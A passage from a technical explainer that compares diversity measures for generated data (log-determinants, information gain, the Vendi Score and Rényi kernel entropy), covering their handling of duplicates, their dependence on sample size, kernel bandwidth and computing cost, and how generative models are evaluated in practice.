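Another fix is to draw many random subsets of a fixed size from each set and average their log-determinants, as PaDGAN's diversity score does. If each set's items are drawn independently from a generator, the expected average for subsets of ten is the same whether the set has 100 items or 10,000. Entropy scores such as the Vendi Score lack this property. However, duplicates make the average erratic. If 1,000 designs include one exact copy, a random subset of ten contains both the original and the copy with a probability of about 0.00009. With 1,000 subsets, there is a 9% chance that at least one contains both, which makes the average −∞.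 Otherwise, the copy has almost no effect. Adding ε to the diagonal keeps the average finite but again requires choosing ε.

The score also depends on the subset size. With subsets of two, it is an average of log(1 − *s*²) over pairs, so it depends only on pairwise similarities. If a generator produces ten kinds of item equally often, a subset of ten contains all ten kinds only once in about 2,750 draws, so almost every subset has repeats. Subsets of five would be more informative for such a generator.

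### Scale and the log determinant distance

Multiplying a kernel by a constant *c* multiplies each of the *N* eigenvalues by *c*, so

$$\log\det(cL)=N\log c+\log\det(L).$$

Doubling the kernel adds about 34,700 to the log-determinant of 50,000 items, even though the items haven't changed. Such a change of scale can go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues write the RBF kernel for embeddings of length 1 as exp(2γ*x*·*y*), where a larger γ means a narrower kernel. This is the standard formula, exp(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²), multiplied by *e*<sup>2γ</sup>. With γ = 1, the extra factor adds 2 to the log-determinant for each item, or 100,000 for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Scores from two programs that use different versions would not be comparable. Taking the *n*-th root of the determinant reduces the effect to a fixed factor *c*, but that factor must still be the same for both sets.

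Size caused trouble in the same data. Wang and colleagues found that Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 instructions, had a much higher log-determinant than datasets cut to about 50,000, although it was less diverse when they compared equal numbers of selected examples. Their solution is the log determinant distance,

$$\mathrm{LDD}=\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{\det(R)}{\det(L)},$$

where *R* is the kernel matrix of a reference dataset of the same size. They make the reference by drawing random points on a sphere with as many dimensions as the embeddings, and treat it as maximally diverse. A lower distance means a more diverse dataset. A change of scale cancels because it multiplies both determinants by the same *c*<sup>*N*</sup>. The score correlated with how well models followed instructions after training on the datasets.

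If the reference items were completely unrelated, det(*R*) would be 1 and the distance would be minus the logarithm of Ahmed and Fuge's *n*-th root. For the two composting schemes, it would be 0.23. The distance therefore keeps much of the root's dependence on size, and the reference cancels that dependence only to the extent that its own log-determinant per item changes with *N*. Besides dividing by *N*, Wang and colleagues controlled for size by cutting all but two smaller datasets to 50,000 examples.

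The reference also depends on the kernel. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, and two vectors at right angles have an RBF similarity of 0.135 when γ = 1. With γ = 10, which Wang and colleagues use for one of their embeddings, the similarity is about 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. Distances from different kernels are therefore not comparable, even though a constant factor does not affect the score. The reference is also not guaranteed to be the most diverse set possible. Two vectors that point in opposite directions have a similarity of only 0.018 when γ = 1, so they would score slightly better than a reference pair at right angles, and their distance would be −0.009. Wang and colleagues' statement that the distance cannot be negative depends on their assumption about the reference. A more common problem than a negative distance is a duplicate in the dataset, which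 makes det(*L*) zero and the distance infinite.

The name can also mislead. Su and colleagues use LDD to mean "log-determinant diversity" and credit the idea to Wang and colleagues, but their formula, log det(*K* + ε*I*), has no reference, does not divide by set size, and gives higher values for more diverse sets.

### Information gain

The function log det(*I* + *K*/σ²) avoids the collapse in another way. It comes from the problem of where to place sensors. Suppose someone wants to know the temperature everywhere in a building but can measure it in only a few places. A Gaussian process is a probability model of such an unknown function, in which a kernel says how strongly the values at any two places are correlated. Each reading has random error with variance σ². Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the amount by which readings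 at a set of places reduce the uncertainty about the whole function:

$$\tfrac12\log\det\!\left(I+\sigma^{-2}K\right).$$

The information gain is the entropy of the readings minus the entropy of their errors. For normal distributions, it equals half the difference between the logarithms of two determinants. The numbers below leave out the factor of one half, which does not affect rankings.

With σ² = 1, one item scores log 2, or 0.69. Two unrelated items score 1.39, and two identical ones score log 3, or 1.10. The copy adds 0.41 because a second reading in the same place still helps average out the error. *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models* (2026) gives the gain from each step of greedy selection as ½ log(1 + *v*/σ²), where *v* is the remaining uncertainty about the new place after the earlier readings. This gain is never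 negative. The proof in *On submodularity of the expected information gain* (2025) that the function is strictly monotone and submodular uses the same kind of step, in which each item adds the logarithm of one plus a positive number.

Information gain is closely related to the repair with ε, since

$$\log\det(K+\varepsilon I)=\log\det(I+K/\varepsilon)+n\log\varepsilon.$$

If σ² = ε, the two scores differ only by the term *n* log ε, so they always rank sets of equal size in the same order. That term accounts for most of the −132,850. Without it, each zero eigenvalue of the 10,000 texts contributes log 1 = 0, and with ε = 10<sup>−6</sup> the score ranges from 23 for 10,000 copies of one text to about 6,560 for a perfectly spread set.

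A drawback of information gain is that copies raise the score. With σ² = 1, ten copies of one idea score log 11, or 2.40, while three unrelated ideas score only 2.08. A smaller σ² makes copies worth less relative to unrelated ideas. With σ² = 0.01, ten copies score 6.9 and two unrelated ideas score 9.2. Information gain therefore suits comparisons between sets of the same size, or problems in which a larger set is better.

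In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write a group of responses to each prompt. The training objective adds a multiple of the log-determinant of the responses' similarity matrix *L* to their quality scores. With the plain log-determinant, near-copies produced huge negative values, and training worked only with a carefully chosen multiple. They therefore switched to log det(*I* + *L*), which for *k* responses lies between 0 and *k* log 2, or about 0.69*k*. The upper limit holds because the eigenvalues of *L* average 1.

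They also varied the weight on *I*, which corresponds to σ². On a set of general instructions, the results changed considerably.

| Weight on *I* | Share of distinct four-word sequences | Average quality of a response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 6.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 3.44 |

A low weight penalizes near-copies so heavily that the model gives up quality to avoid them. Although the weight looks like a numerical detail, it determines how much diversity counts, both in training and in a score.

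A small experiment shows that the determinant still penalizes copies enough to be useful when the identity matrix is added. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained models to recommend a city to travel to and drew 100 answers from each. The model trained on quality alone recommended Tokyo 97 times. The model trained on the average distance between pairs of answers named four cities, and 85 of its answers were New Orleans or Asheville. The model trained on the determinant named eleven cities, and its most frequent answer was Budapest, with 45. A set divided between two distant answers has a large average distance, but its similarity matrix has only two large eigenvalues.

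### Copies and coverage scores

Coverage scores need no correction for duplicates. A second copy of an item covers no new concept and is no closer to any reference item than the first, so it changes neither the concept count nor the facility location score. The cluster reward does rise, because the copy adds to the total under the square root.

Here is what several scores do to two unrelated ideas, the same two ideas with a copy of each, and four unrelated ideas.

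| Score | Two ideas | Two ideas, each twice | Four ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant or its *n*-th root | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| log det(*K* + ε*I*), ε = 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0 | −26.2 | 0 |
| log det(*I* + *K*) | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.77 |
| Expected size of a DPP draw | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Average distance (1 − similarity) | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Facility location, with the four ideas as reference | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The determinant and the average distance don't distinguish two unrelated ideas from four. Facility location does, but it doesn't show whether a generator repeats itself. Removing duplicates before computing a determinant has the same drawback. A generator that produces one idea nine times and another once would get the same score as one that produces each five times, which hides the repetition from a user worried about mode collapse. It is better to report the share of duplicates alongside the score.

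Measures based on distances can also misjudge copies. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, made datasets of 10,000 examples with only 100 distinct ones. They found that the sum of all pairwise distances barely reflects this redundancy, because large distances dominate the total. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is too sensitive to copies. It is 0 whenever every example has a copy, whether the dataset has 100 distinct examples or just one.

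The weakness of coverage scores is that they tend to rise with set size. They are monotone, so adding samples never lowers the score. Suppose a generator produces 20 kinds of idea equally often. Ten samples cover 8.0 kinds on average, 50 cover 18.5, and 100 cover 19.9. A narrower generator with only 12 kinds covers 11.8 with 50 samples, so it scores higher than the broader one does with ten. Yang and colleagues avoid this by fixing every dataset at 10,000 examples, as Su and colleagues do in their benchmark. Su and colleagues also warn that scores defined as sums over items or pairs, such as the sum of pairwise distances, grow with the size of the set.

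Facility location also grows with the size of the reference set. Dividing by the number of reference items gives the average similarity between a reference item and its closest match in the generated set, which lies between 0 and 1 if the similarities do. With the four food ideas as the reference, *Compost It!* and the festival score 2.61, or 0.65 after division. Dividing makes scores from references of different sizes easier to interpret, but it doesn't correct for the number of generated items.

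### Computing costs

Computing a determinant by Cholesky factorisation takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³, after the *n*²*d* steps needed for the similarities. Programs usually add the logarithms of the heights instead of multiplying the heights, because the determinant can become too small to store at full accuracy. In standard double precision, this happens at about 2,000 items if every pair has a similarity of 0.3.

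Su and colleagues took 9.6 seconds to compute the average pairwise distance for 10,000 texts with 384-dimensional embeddings. The log-determinant took 0.55 times as long and the Vendi Score 0.03 times. Much of the gap between the log-determinant and the Vendi Score comes from a shortcut. If the rows of a matrix *B* are the embeddings, then det(*I* + *BB*<sup>T</sup>) = det(*I* + *B*<sup>T</sup>*B*), as Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues note. Here the matrix on the left has 10,000 rows and the one on the right has 384. Su and colleagues use a shortcut of this kind for the Vendi Score but factorise the large matrix for the log-determinant. The shortcut is exact, but it requires a kernel with few dimensions, such as cosine similarity. An RBF kernel requires the full matrix, which takes 20 gigabytes in double precision for 50,000 items.

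Facility location needs one similarity for each pair of a set member and a reference item. Scoring 10,000 items against 100,000 reference items takes a billion similarities, but the computation only doubles when either collection doubles. For determinants, using random subsets takes the least computation. Factorising the matrices for a thousand subsets of ten items takes fewer than a million steps.

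Selecting a diverse subset costs more than scoring one, because greedy selection has to know what every remaining item would add. Earlier exact methods took a number of steps proportional to *M*⁴ for a pool of *M* items. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, reduced this to *M*³, or *N*²*M* if one needs only *N* items. ("MAP inference" means finding the most probable subset.) Their algorithm never recomputes a determinant. For each candidate *i* it stores the squared height *d<sub>i</sub>*² above the space of the items chosen so far, and a list **c**<sub>*i*</sub> of the candidate's coordinates within that space. After choosing item *j*, it updates every other candidate:

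$$e_i=\frac{L_{ji}-\mathbf{c}_j\cdot\mathbf{c}_i}{d_j},\qquad d_i^2\leftarrow d_i^2-e_i^2,$$

and adds *e<sub>i</sub>* to the end of the candidate's list. The next choice is the candidate with the largest remaining height.

For the food ideas, all squared heights start at 1. After choosing *Compost It!*, the algorithm computes *e* = 0.61 for kerbside pickup, whose squared height falls to 0.63. The festival and the online farm stay close to 1, so the algorithm chooses them next and kerbside pickup last.

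In tests with pools of up to 6,000 items, the algorithm was about 100 times faster than an earlier exact method and gave the same result. For film and song recommendations on a laptop, it chose 20 items from several hundred candidates in under a millisecond on average, while a coverage-based method took 24 to 120 milliseconds. The heights of the chosen items never increase, and they reach 0 once the number of items exceeds the rank of the matrix, so the algorithm stops when the next height falls below a small threshold. With a cosine kernel and 384 dimensions, it can't choose more than 384 items.

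Hemmi and colleagues sped up the algorithm further by combining it with lazy updates. Because of submodularity, a candidate's old gain is an upper limit on its current one, so a candidate whose old gain is below the best current gain needs no update in that round.

Wang and colleagues compute the log determinant distance by running the greedy algorithm on both the dataset and its reference. One factorisation of each matrix would give the same number, since the order of the examples doesn't change a determinant. The greedy order is useful because it also produces a curve that shows how much each further example adds and where a dataset starts to repeat itself.

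## Entropy scores from the same similarity matrix

The similarity matrix of the two composting schemes has eigenvalues of 1.61 and 0.39, whose product is the determinant, 0.63. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum, 2, gives 0.805 and 0.195, which add up to 1 like the shares of two species in a population. Ecologists summarise such shares by an effective number of species, the exponential of their entropy. It is 2 if both species are equally common, and it approaches 1 as one of them takes over. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, apply the same formula to the eigenvalues. For *n* items whose similarity matrix has ones on the diagonal and eigenvalues λ<sub>*i*</sub>, the score is

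$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{n},$$

where an eigenvalue of 0 adds nothing to the sum.

The two composting schemes have a Vendi Score of 1.64. Two copies of one scheme would score 1, and two unrelated ideas would score 2. All four food ideas together score 3.62. The score of *n* items lies between 1 and *n*. Doubling the number of equally common, unrelated kinds doubles the score, so ratios of scores are meaningful. "Vendi" stands for von Neumann diversity, after the physicist who defined this entropy for quantum systems.

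Friedman and Dieng prove that merging identical items and adding their shares leaves the score unchanged. A set with five copies each of two unrelated ideas therefore scores 2, while a set with nine copies of one and one of the other scores 1.38. The determinant is 0 for both sets.

Rényi kernel entropy (RKE), which Jalali, Li and Farnia proposed in 2023, uses the same shares with another entropy. Alfréd Rényi defined a family of entropies with a parameter α, called the order:

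$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha.$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes the entropy in the Vendi Score. RKE uses α = 2, and its exponential is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. That sum equals the average squared similarity over all *n*² pairs, counting each item's pair with itself, so

$$\mathrm{RKE}=\Big(\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\Big)^{-1}.$$

For the compost pair, the four squared similarities are 1, 1, 0.37 and 0.37. Their average is 0.686, and the score is 1.46. Su and colleagues use the name RKE for the logarithm of this number, while *Be More Diverse than the Most Diverse* (2024), a paper on mixing the output of several generative models, calls the number itself the "RKE mode count". Below, RKE means the number itself.

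A higher order gives more weight to the common kinds. Suppose a generator produces twenty unrelated kinds of item, ten of them 9% of the time each and the other ten 1% of the time each. The Vendi Score of its output is 13.8 and the RKE is 12.2. Without the rare kinds, both would be 10.

### Small eigenvalues and large ones

Ten unrelated ideas have a determinant of 1 and a Vendi Score of 10. Replacing one of them with a near-copy of another, with similarity *s* between the two, changes two of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues from 1 to 1 + *s* and 1 − *s* and leaves the other eight at 1.

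| Similarity of the near-copy to its original | Log-determinant | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | −1.66 | 9.06 |
| 0.99 | −3.92 | 8.76 |
| 0.9999 | −8.52 | 8.71 |
| 1 | −∞ | 8.71 |

The smallest eigenvalues dominate the log-determinant, while the larger ones dominate the entropy. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so it falls without limit as the eigenvalue 1 − *s* shrinks to 0. In the entropy, the same eigenvalue contributes −*p* log *p*, where *p* is its share of the total, and this term goes to 0 as *p* does. The rest of the change in entropy comes from the eigenvalue that grows. For an exact copy, two shares of 0.1 become a single share of 0.2, which contributes 0.32 to the entropy, down from 0.46 for the two together.

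The determinant detects redundancy anywhere in the set, while the Vendi Score estimates how many sizeable groups the items form and how evenly the items are spread across those groups. The two measures can rank sets of the same size in opposite orders, as these three sets of ten items show.

| Ten items | Determinant | Vendi Score | RKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine unrelated items and a copy of one of them | 0 | 8.71 | 8.33 |
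| Every pair has a similarity of 0.3 | 0.149 | 7.72 | 5.52 |
| Two unrelated groups of five, with similarities of 0.8 inside each group | 0.00005 | 3.88 | 2.81 |

The determinant ranks the set with the copy last of the three, below a set that contains only two kinds of item, while both entropy scores rank it first. For checking a generator for mode collapse, the entropy ranking is clearly better. The determinant suits choosing ten experiments to run, where a repeat would waste money, because an entropy barely changes when a large set contains a single copy. Replacing one of 1,000 unrelated items with a copy lowers the Vendi Score only from 1,000 to 998.6.

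For two items, the scores always give the same ranking, since both fall as the similarity rises. They also rank the earlier sets of three the same way, with a Vendi Score of 2.76 when all similarities are 0.3 and 2.16 when there is a single near-copy. Oddly, both the determinant and the Vendi Score can rise when two items become more similar. If A and C each have a similarity of 0.5 with B, raising the similarity between A and C from 0 to 0.25 raises the determinant, and it raises the Vendi Score slightly, from 2.495 to 2.501. RKE falls from 2.25 to 2.18, because a higher positive similarity always increases the average of the squared similarities.

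Friedman and Dieng also compare the Vendi Score with the average dissimilarity between items, which chemists often use for generated molecules. For example, each item could have a shape and a colour, and the similarity between two items could be 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. One set has two blue circles and two yellow squares. The other has a blue circle, a blue square, a yellow circle and a yellow square. The average similarity between different items is one third in both sets, but the Vendi Score is 2 for the first set and 2.83 for the second, where colour doesn't predict shape. The determinant is 0 for both. The first set contains copies. In the second, the blue circle and the yellow square together have the same features as the other two items together, so the four arrows span no volume.

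### The case against determinants as scores

Friedman and Dieng write that the probability a DPP assigns to a set is "not commonly used for evaluating diversity", and give two limitations. The probability is always 0 if the set contains a duplicate, and a squared volume is arguably harder to interpret than an effective number of items. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (Nguyen and Dieng, 2024) repeats the point about duplicates.

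The objection about duplicates applies to the plain determinant, but not to the expected size of a DPP sample or to log det(*I* + *K*).

The objection about interpretation is also fair, but an effective number depends on its kernel. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ospanov, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models*, estimate its RKE at 997, which looks like a count of the classes. Farnia and colleagues report 37 for the same dataset, also with DINOv2 embeddings. Both groups used an RBF kernel, but the first set the bandwidth to 25 and the second to 35, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The squared similarity of two images at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²/σ²). If *d*² is about 4,300 for a typical pair, the reciprocal of the squared similarity is about 1,000 at the first bandwidth and 34 at the second. It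 is correct to call ImageNet as diverse as 37 unrelated images or as diverse as 997, so only scores with the same kernel and bandwidth can be compared.

### Monotone and submodular?

The Vendi Score is neither monotone nor submodular. Two unrelated ideas score 2, and adding a copy of the first lowers the score to 1.89, so it is not monotone. Adding a copy of the second as well brings the score back to 2. The copy of the second idea therefore lowers the score by 0.11 when added to the two original ideas, but raises it by 0.11 when the set already contains the copy of the first. Under submodularity, the gain from adding an item can't rise as the set grows, so the score is not submodular. The same example shows that its logarithm is neither monotone nor submodular.

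Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, nevertheless count the logarithm of the Vendi Score as submodular, along with the log-determinant. Their theorem uses one fixed matrix for the whole pool. For each subset *X*, it takes the rows and columns for the items in *X* and sums a function φ over the eigenvalues of that submatrix. The sum is submodular if −φ′, the negative of the slope, is "matrix monotone", which means that it preserves the order between positive semidefinite matrices. The logarithm meets this condition and gives the log-determinant, and −λ log λ meets it and gives an entropy.

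The difference lies in the division by *n*. Friedman and Dieng divide by the size of the set they are scoring, which changes with every item added, whereas the theorem needs a matrix that stays the same. If *f*(*X*) is the sum of −λ log λ over the eigenvalues of the undivided similarity matrix, then

$$\log \mathrm{VS}(X)=\log n+\frac{f(X)}{n}.$$

The function *f* is submodular and ranks sets of equal size exactly as the Vendi Score does. Greedy selection compares only sets of equal size at each step, so it chooses the same items with either function. Bilmes and colleagues also sped up the selection about 35,000-fold on average by updating the eigenvalues instead of recomputing them, which made it practical for datasets as large as ImageNet.

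But the 63% guarantee for greedy selection does not carry over to the score. The function *f* is never positive when the matrix has ones on the diagonal, so the guarantee cannot apply to it directly. Dividing the whole matrix by the pool size *N* makes the function positive for small subsets, and it then equals (*n*/*N*)(log(*N*/*n*) + log VS). For ten items from a pool of 1,000, the sum in the second parentheses is 6.9 if the items are unrelated and 4.6 if they are ten copies of one item. Since 63% of 6.9 is 4.4, ten copies would meet the guarantee.

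### How the score grows with the sample

A sample of 100 items cannot have a Vendi Score above 100, even if the generator can produce thousands of kinds of item. Farnia and colleagues prove that the expected logarithm of the score never falls as the sample grows, if the items are independent draws from one source. Their proof removes one random item from a sample of *n* + 1. It uses the matrix that sums over items, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the similarity matrix. For the full sample, this matrix is the average of the matrices for all the leave-one-out samples. The entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies, so the expected logarithm of the score is at least as high for the larger sample. A particular item can still lower the score, as the copy did when it took the score from 2 to 1.89, but the next random draw does not lower the logarithm of the score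 on average.

Statisticians have known the size of this bias since the 1950s for the case where different kinds have no partial similarity. With *r* kinds and a large sample of *n*, the estimated entropy is too low by about (*r* − 1)/(2*n*) on average. A generator that produces 1,000 unrelated kinds equally often should score 1,000, but it scores only about 900 with 5,000 samples and about 975 with 20,000. Repeating the measurement at the same sample size narrows the error bars but leaves the bias unchanged.

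Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) argue that such a guarantee may not be informative at the sample sizes people use, which are usually below 20,000 because computing the eigenvalues takes on the order of *n*³ steps. They scored increasingly large random samples of ImageNet photographs. With cosine similarity on embeddings of 768 entries, the Vendi Score had almost levelled off at 5,000 images, but with an RBF kernel of bandwidth 30, it was still rising markedly at 20,000. This is because the cosine kernel has at most 768 non-zero eigenvalues to estimate, while with the RBF kernel new images keep adding small eigenvalues.

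Their remedy is a truncated Vendi Score. It keeps the *t* largest eigenvalues, spreads the sum of the rest equally among them and computes the entropy of the result. With any kernel, a sample size proportional to *t* is enough to estimate it. But the truncated score can never exceed *t*, so the user's choice of *t* limits how much diversity it can measure.

Ospanov and Farnia also prove that RKE converges for every kernel, and on ImageNet it came close to its limit with fewer than 10,000 images. RKE is still biased downward, which follows from its formula. Of the *n*² pairs, *n* pair an item with itself and have a similarity of 1. These self-pairs inflate the average squared similarity, and their weight shrinks only as 1/*n*. If the true value is 37, a sample of 10,000 gives about 36.9. If it is 1,000, a sample of 10,000 gives about 909 and a sample of 1,000 gives only 500. RKE therefore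 settles quickly when the kernel is wide enough to make the true value small, as it was in their experiment. Leaving the self-pairs out would remove the bias in the average squared similarity.

Ospanov and colleagues prove that every member of the family except RKE requires at least as much computation as multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices. In their timings on ImageNet, an exact Vendi Score took 286 seconds for 10,000 images and 5,488 seconds for 30,000, and the computer ran out of memory at 40,000 and above. Their approximation replaces each embedding with a vector of the cosines and sines of several thousand random projections, chosen so that the inner products of these vectors approximate the RBF kernel. They then compute the score from a matrix with one row per vector entry, however many images there are. With 8,000 entries per vector, scoring 250,000 images took 267 seconds.

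To see what the extra images change, they looked at the photographs that most closely matched each leading eigenvector. Each eigenvector's photographs should form one recognisable group. With 10,000 images, one group contained both elephants and foxes. The groups became more coherent with 50,000, 100,000 and 250,000 images. This is a judgement by eye on four groups, but it suggests that small samples also make the groups whose shares the entropy measures less distinct.

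Sample size also complicates a comparison in the paper's table of ImageNet scores. The real photographs have a Vendi Score of 9,177, computed from 100,000 images, and the best image generator has 8,627, computed from 50,000. Real data would probably still lead at equal sizes, but we can't tell from the table by how much.

### Real and generated images at equal sample sizes

Farnia and colleagues compared real and generated images using samples of equal size. The generated images came from existing sets produced by well-known models, and the real ones from the datasets behind those models: ImageNet, FFHQ (faces), MS-COCO (everyday scenes) and LSUN (bedrooms). At each sample size up to 20,000, they scored several random subsets of the real images and of each model's output, then averaged the scores for each source. The real images scored higher than every model's output at every size. This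 also held with cosine similarity, and with three other embedding networks the real images scored at least as high as the generated ones.

| Images | Vendi Score, real | Highest among the models | Lowest among the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,534 | 2,280 | 1,655 |
| Faces | 513 | 344 | 153 |
| Bedrooms | 275 | 239 | 197 |

The order of the entropy affects how models rank. On ImageNet, a latent diffusion model had the highest RKE of six models but the second-lowest Vendi Score. The model presumably spread its images more evenly over the large groups but produced less of the fine variation that adds small eigenvalues.

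Farnia and colleagues attribute the gap between real and generated images to this bias. A finite training set has lower entropy than the population it comes from, so a model that matches its training set closely will also be less diverse than the population. They tested this by training StyleGAN-XL on all of ImageNet, half of it and a tenth of it.

| Training images | Vendi Score | RKE |
|---|---|---|
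| All | 2,203 | 31.3 |
| Half | 1,432 | 20.8 |
| A tenth | 255 | 15.0 |

Diversity clearly falls with less training data, and a diffusion model trained on faces showed the same trend. But the bias in the training sets is too small to explain a drop this large. A tenth of ImageNet is about 100,000 photographs, five times as many as the largest sample Farnia and colleagues scored. If the subset is random, their theorem implies that it should score at least as high as a smaller sample of real photographs. The model trained on it scored about a tenth as much as the real images, so most of the loss must have happened in training. Farnia and colleagues also observe that the models did not reproduce their smaller training sets well enough to recover the diversity.

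Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, mainly study scores that measure the distance between generated and reference samples. They took two samples of embeddings from the same collection of music, audio or images, altered one in a known way, and checked whether the distance detected the change. With 780 items in each sample, the standard kernels detected a shift of the whole sample in all 20 runs, but detected a rotation of comparable size about its centre in at most 4. On image embeddings, the standard RBF kernel detected the rotation in every run once each sample had 10,000 items.

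More samples would not help an entropy score detect the same change. A rotation preserves all distances within the sample, so every score computed from an RBF matrix alone, including the determinant, stays the same. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski therefore describe scores computed from eigenvalues as measures of how concentrated the output is, not of coverage in general, and recommend reporting these scores relative to a named reference at matched sample sizes.

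They illustrate this with a small language model that writes folk tunes. Raising its temperature, which makes its choices more random, should make the tunes more varied. At each temperature, they drew five random subsets of 5,000 tunes and divided the average Vendi Score by that of equally large subsets of the training tunes. They used cosine similarity on 768-dimensional embeddings, the combination for which Ospanov and Farnia found 5,000 images almost enough.

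| Temperature | Vendi Score relative to the training tunes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 |
| 1.2 | 1.15 |

The standard deviations were 0.02 or less, so the differences between temperatures are real. At temperature 1.2, the ratio shows that the model's tunes are 15% more diverse than the folk tunes it learned from. A ranking by the raw score would put this setting first without showing that it exceeds the diversity of real tunes.

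## Scoring the output of a generative model

Comparing the diversity of two generators takes the same steps whichever score one uses:

1. Draw equally many samples from each generator, with the same prompts and comparable settings.
2. Embed all samples with the same embedding model.
3. Choose a similarity kernel and fix its settings.
4. Compute the score.
5. Repeat with new samples and, if possible, with retrained models.
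6. Compute the same score for real items.
7. Report a measure of quality next to it.

A mistake at any of these steps can change which generator comes out ahead.

### Samples and embeddings

A model that responds to prompts needs a separate score for each prompt, because pooling answers to different prompts hides repetition. If a model always gives the same answer to a given question, ten of its answers to that question have a determinant of 0, but one answer to each of ten unrelated questions gives a determinant of 1. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend averaging the per-prompt scores over the same set of prompts for every model.

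The sampling settings matter as much as the prompts. A higher temperature usually makes a language model's answers more varied and worse, so comparing models at one temperature doesn't show whether one is better or just more random. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues sampled their models at several temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. The model they trained for diversity had the better combination of the two throughout the range.

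The number of samples often depends on cost. In *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*, Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025) scored 20 videos for each of 200 prompts. They showed examples from Google's Veo 3 but did not score it, because 1,000 videos would have cost $3,000.

A single faulty sample can raise a diversity score computed without reference data. If a random string replaces one of ten ideas with pairwise similarities of 0.3, the determinant rises from 0.149 to 0.196. Variation within copies has a much larger effect. If ten copies of one story differ only in their typos, and more typos lower their pairwise similarities from 0.9 to 0.8, the log-determinant rises from −18.5 to −12.4, although the reader still has only one story. The remedy is to check every sample, score equal numbers of valid samples and report the share that failed.

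Regenwetter and colleagues tested two versions of TopoDiff, a model that designs the shape of a load-bearing part. One version received an accurate simulation of the stresses in the part, and the other a quick estimate. For each of 300 loading problems, they drew ten designs from each version and computed a determinant score from the differences in pixels. The version with the estimates produced more diverse designs, scoring 5.87 against 7.14 (lower is better). But 9.0% of its designs contained material unconnected to the rest of the structure, against 6.6% for the other version, and its designs also fell further short of their intended stiffness. Regenwetter and colleagues count the extra diversity as an advantage, since an optimisation program can use the designs as starting points. Some of that diversity may come from faulty designs, though, and scoring only the sound ones would show how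 much.

The embedding can hide differences as well as exaggerate them. Many image scores use networks trained on ImageNet photographs, and Regenwetter and colleagues doubt that such a network extracts anything useful from a drawing of a structure. Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, conclude that the commonly used networks are inadequate for measuring diversity even on ordinary images, and they search for better ones. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) suggests a simple test of whether the embedding captures the distinctions that matter for the task, using pairs of texts that differ by one edit. For the food ideas, one could change "worm farm" to "school garden" and check whether the similarity drops more than it does after a rewording.

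Evaluators should fix the kernel's settings before they see the results, for example by setting the RBF bandwidth to the typical distance between two real items. Otherwise they can try several bandwidths and report one where their preferred model beats the others.

### PaDGAN's experiments

Chen and Ahmed followed most of these steps in 2020 to evaluate PaDGAN, their network for engineering designs, which is trained with a determinant-based loss. To separate the effects of quality and diversity, they compared a plain adversarial network, PaDGAN with a quality exponent of 0 (which rewards only diversity), a network rewarded only for average quality, and the full PaDGAN. They trained each model ten times on each problem and scored the diversity of every trained network by the average log-determinant over random subsets of ten samples, using an RBF kernel with bandwidth 1.

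In one test problem, the training data fills a ring in the plane between radii of 0.25 and 0.5, and quality has six peaks around the ring. Besides diversity and quality, Chen and Ahmed computed an overall score, the entropy of the samples over the six peaks. The score is highest, at log 6 (about 1.79), when every sample lies near a peak and each peak has the same number of samples. The table gives the means over the ten training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for diversity.

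| Model | Diversity | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | −69.1 ± 27.4 | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| Diversity only | −53.6 ± 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Quality only | −152.2 ± 77.6 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| PaDGAN | −57.2 ± 1.2 | 0.70 | 1.49 |

The quality-only model crowded its samples around one peak, which gave it the best quality and the worst diversity. The diversity-only model covered the ring well, including the parts where quality is low. PaDGAN came second on both measures and first overall.

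The intervals are as informative as the means, because the plain network's diversity varied so much between training runs that a single run could have put it close to PaDGAN or far below. Drawing more subsets from one trained network would not have revealed this variation, because it only reduces sampling noise. Claiming that one training method gives more diversity than another requires training each one several times.

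The bandwidth here is also so wide that the diversity score depends heavily on how spread out the samples are. No two training points are more than 1 apart, so all their similarities are at least 0.61, and samples outside the ring can raise the score. In a version of the problem with a thinner ring, the diversity-only model placed samples outside the data, some of them where quality is low. PaDGAN's new samples were mostly in the high-quality regions.

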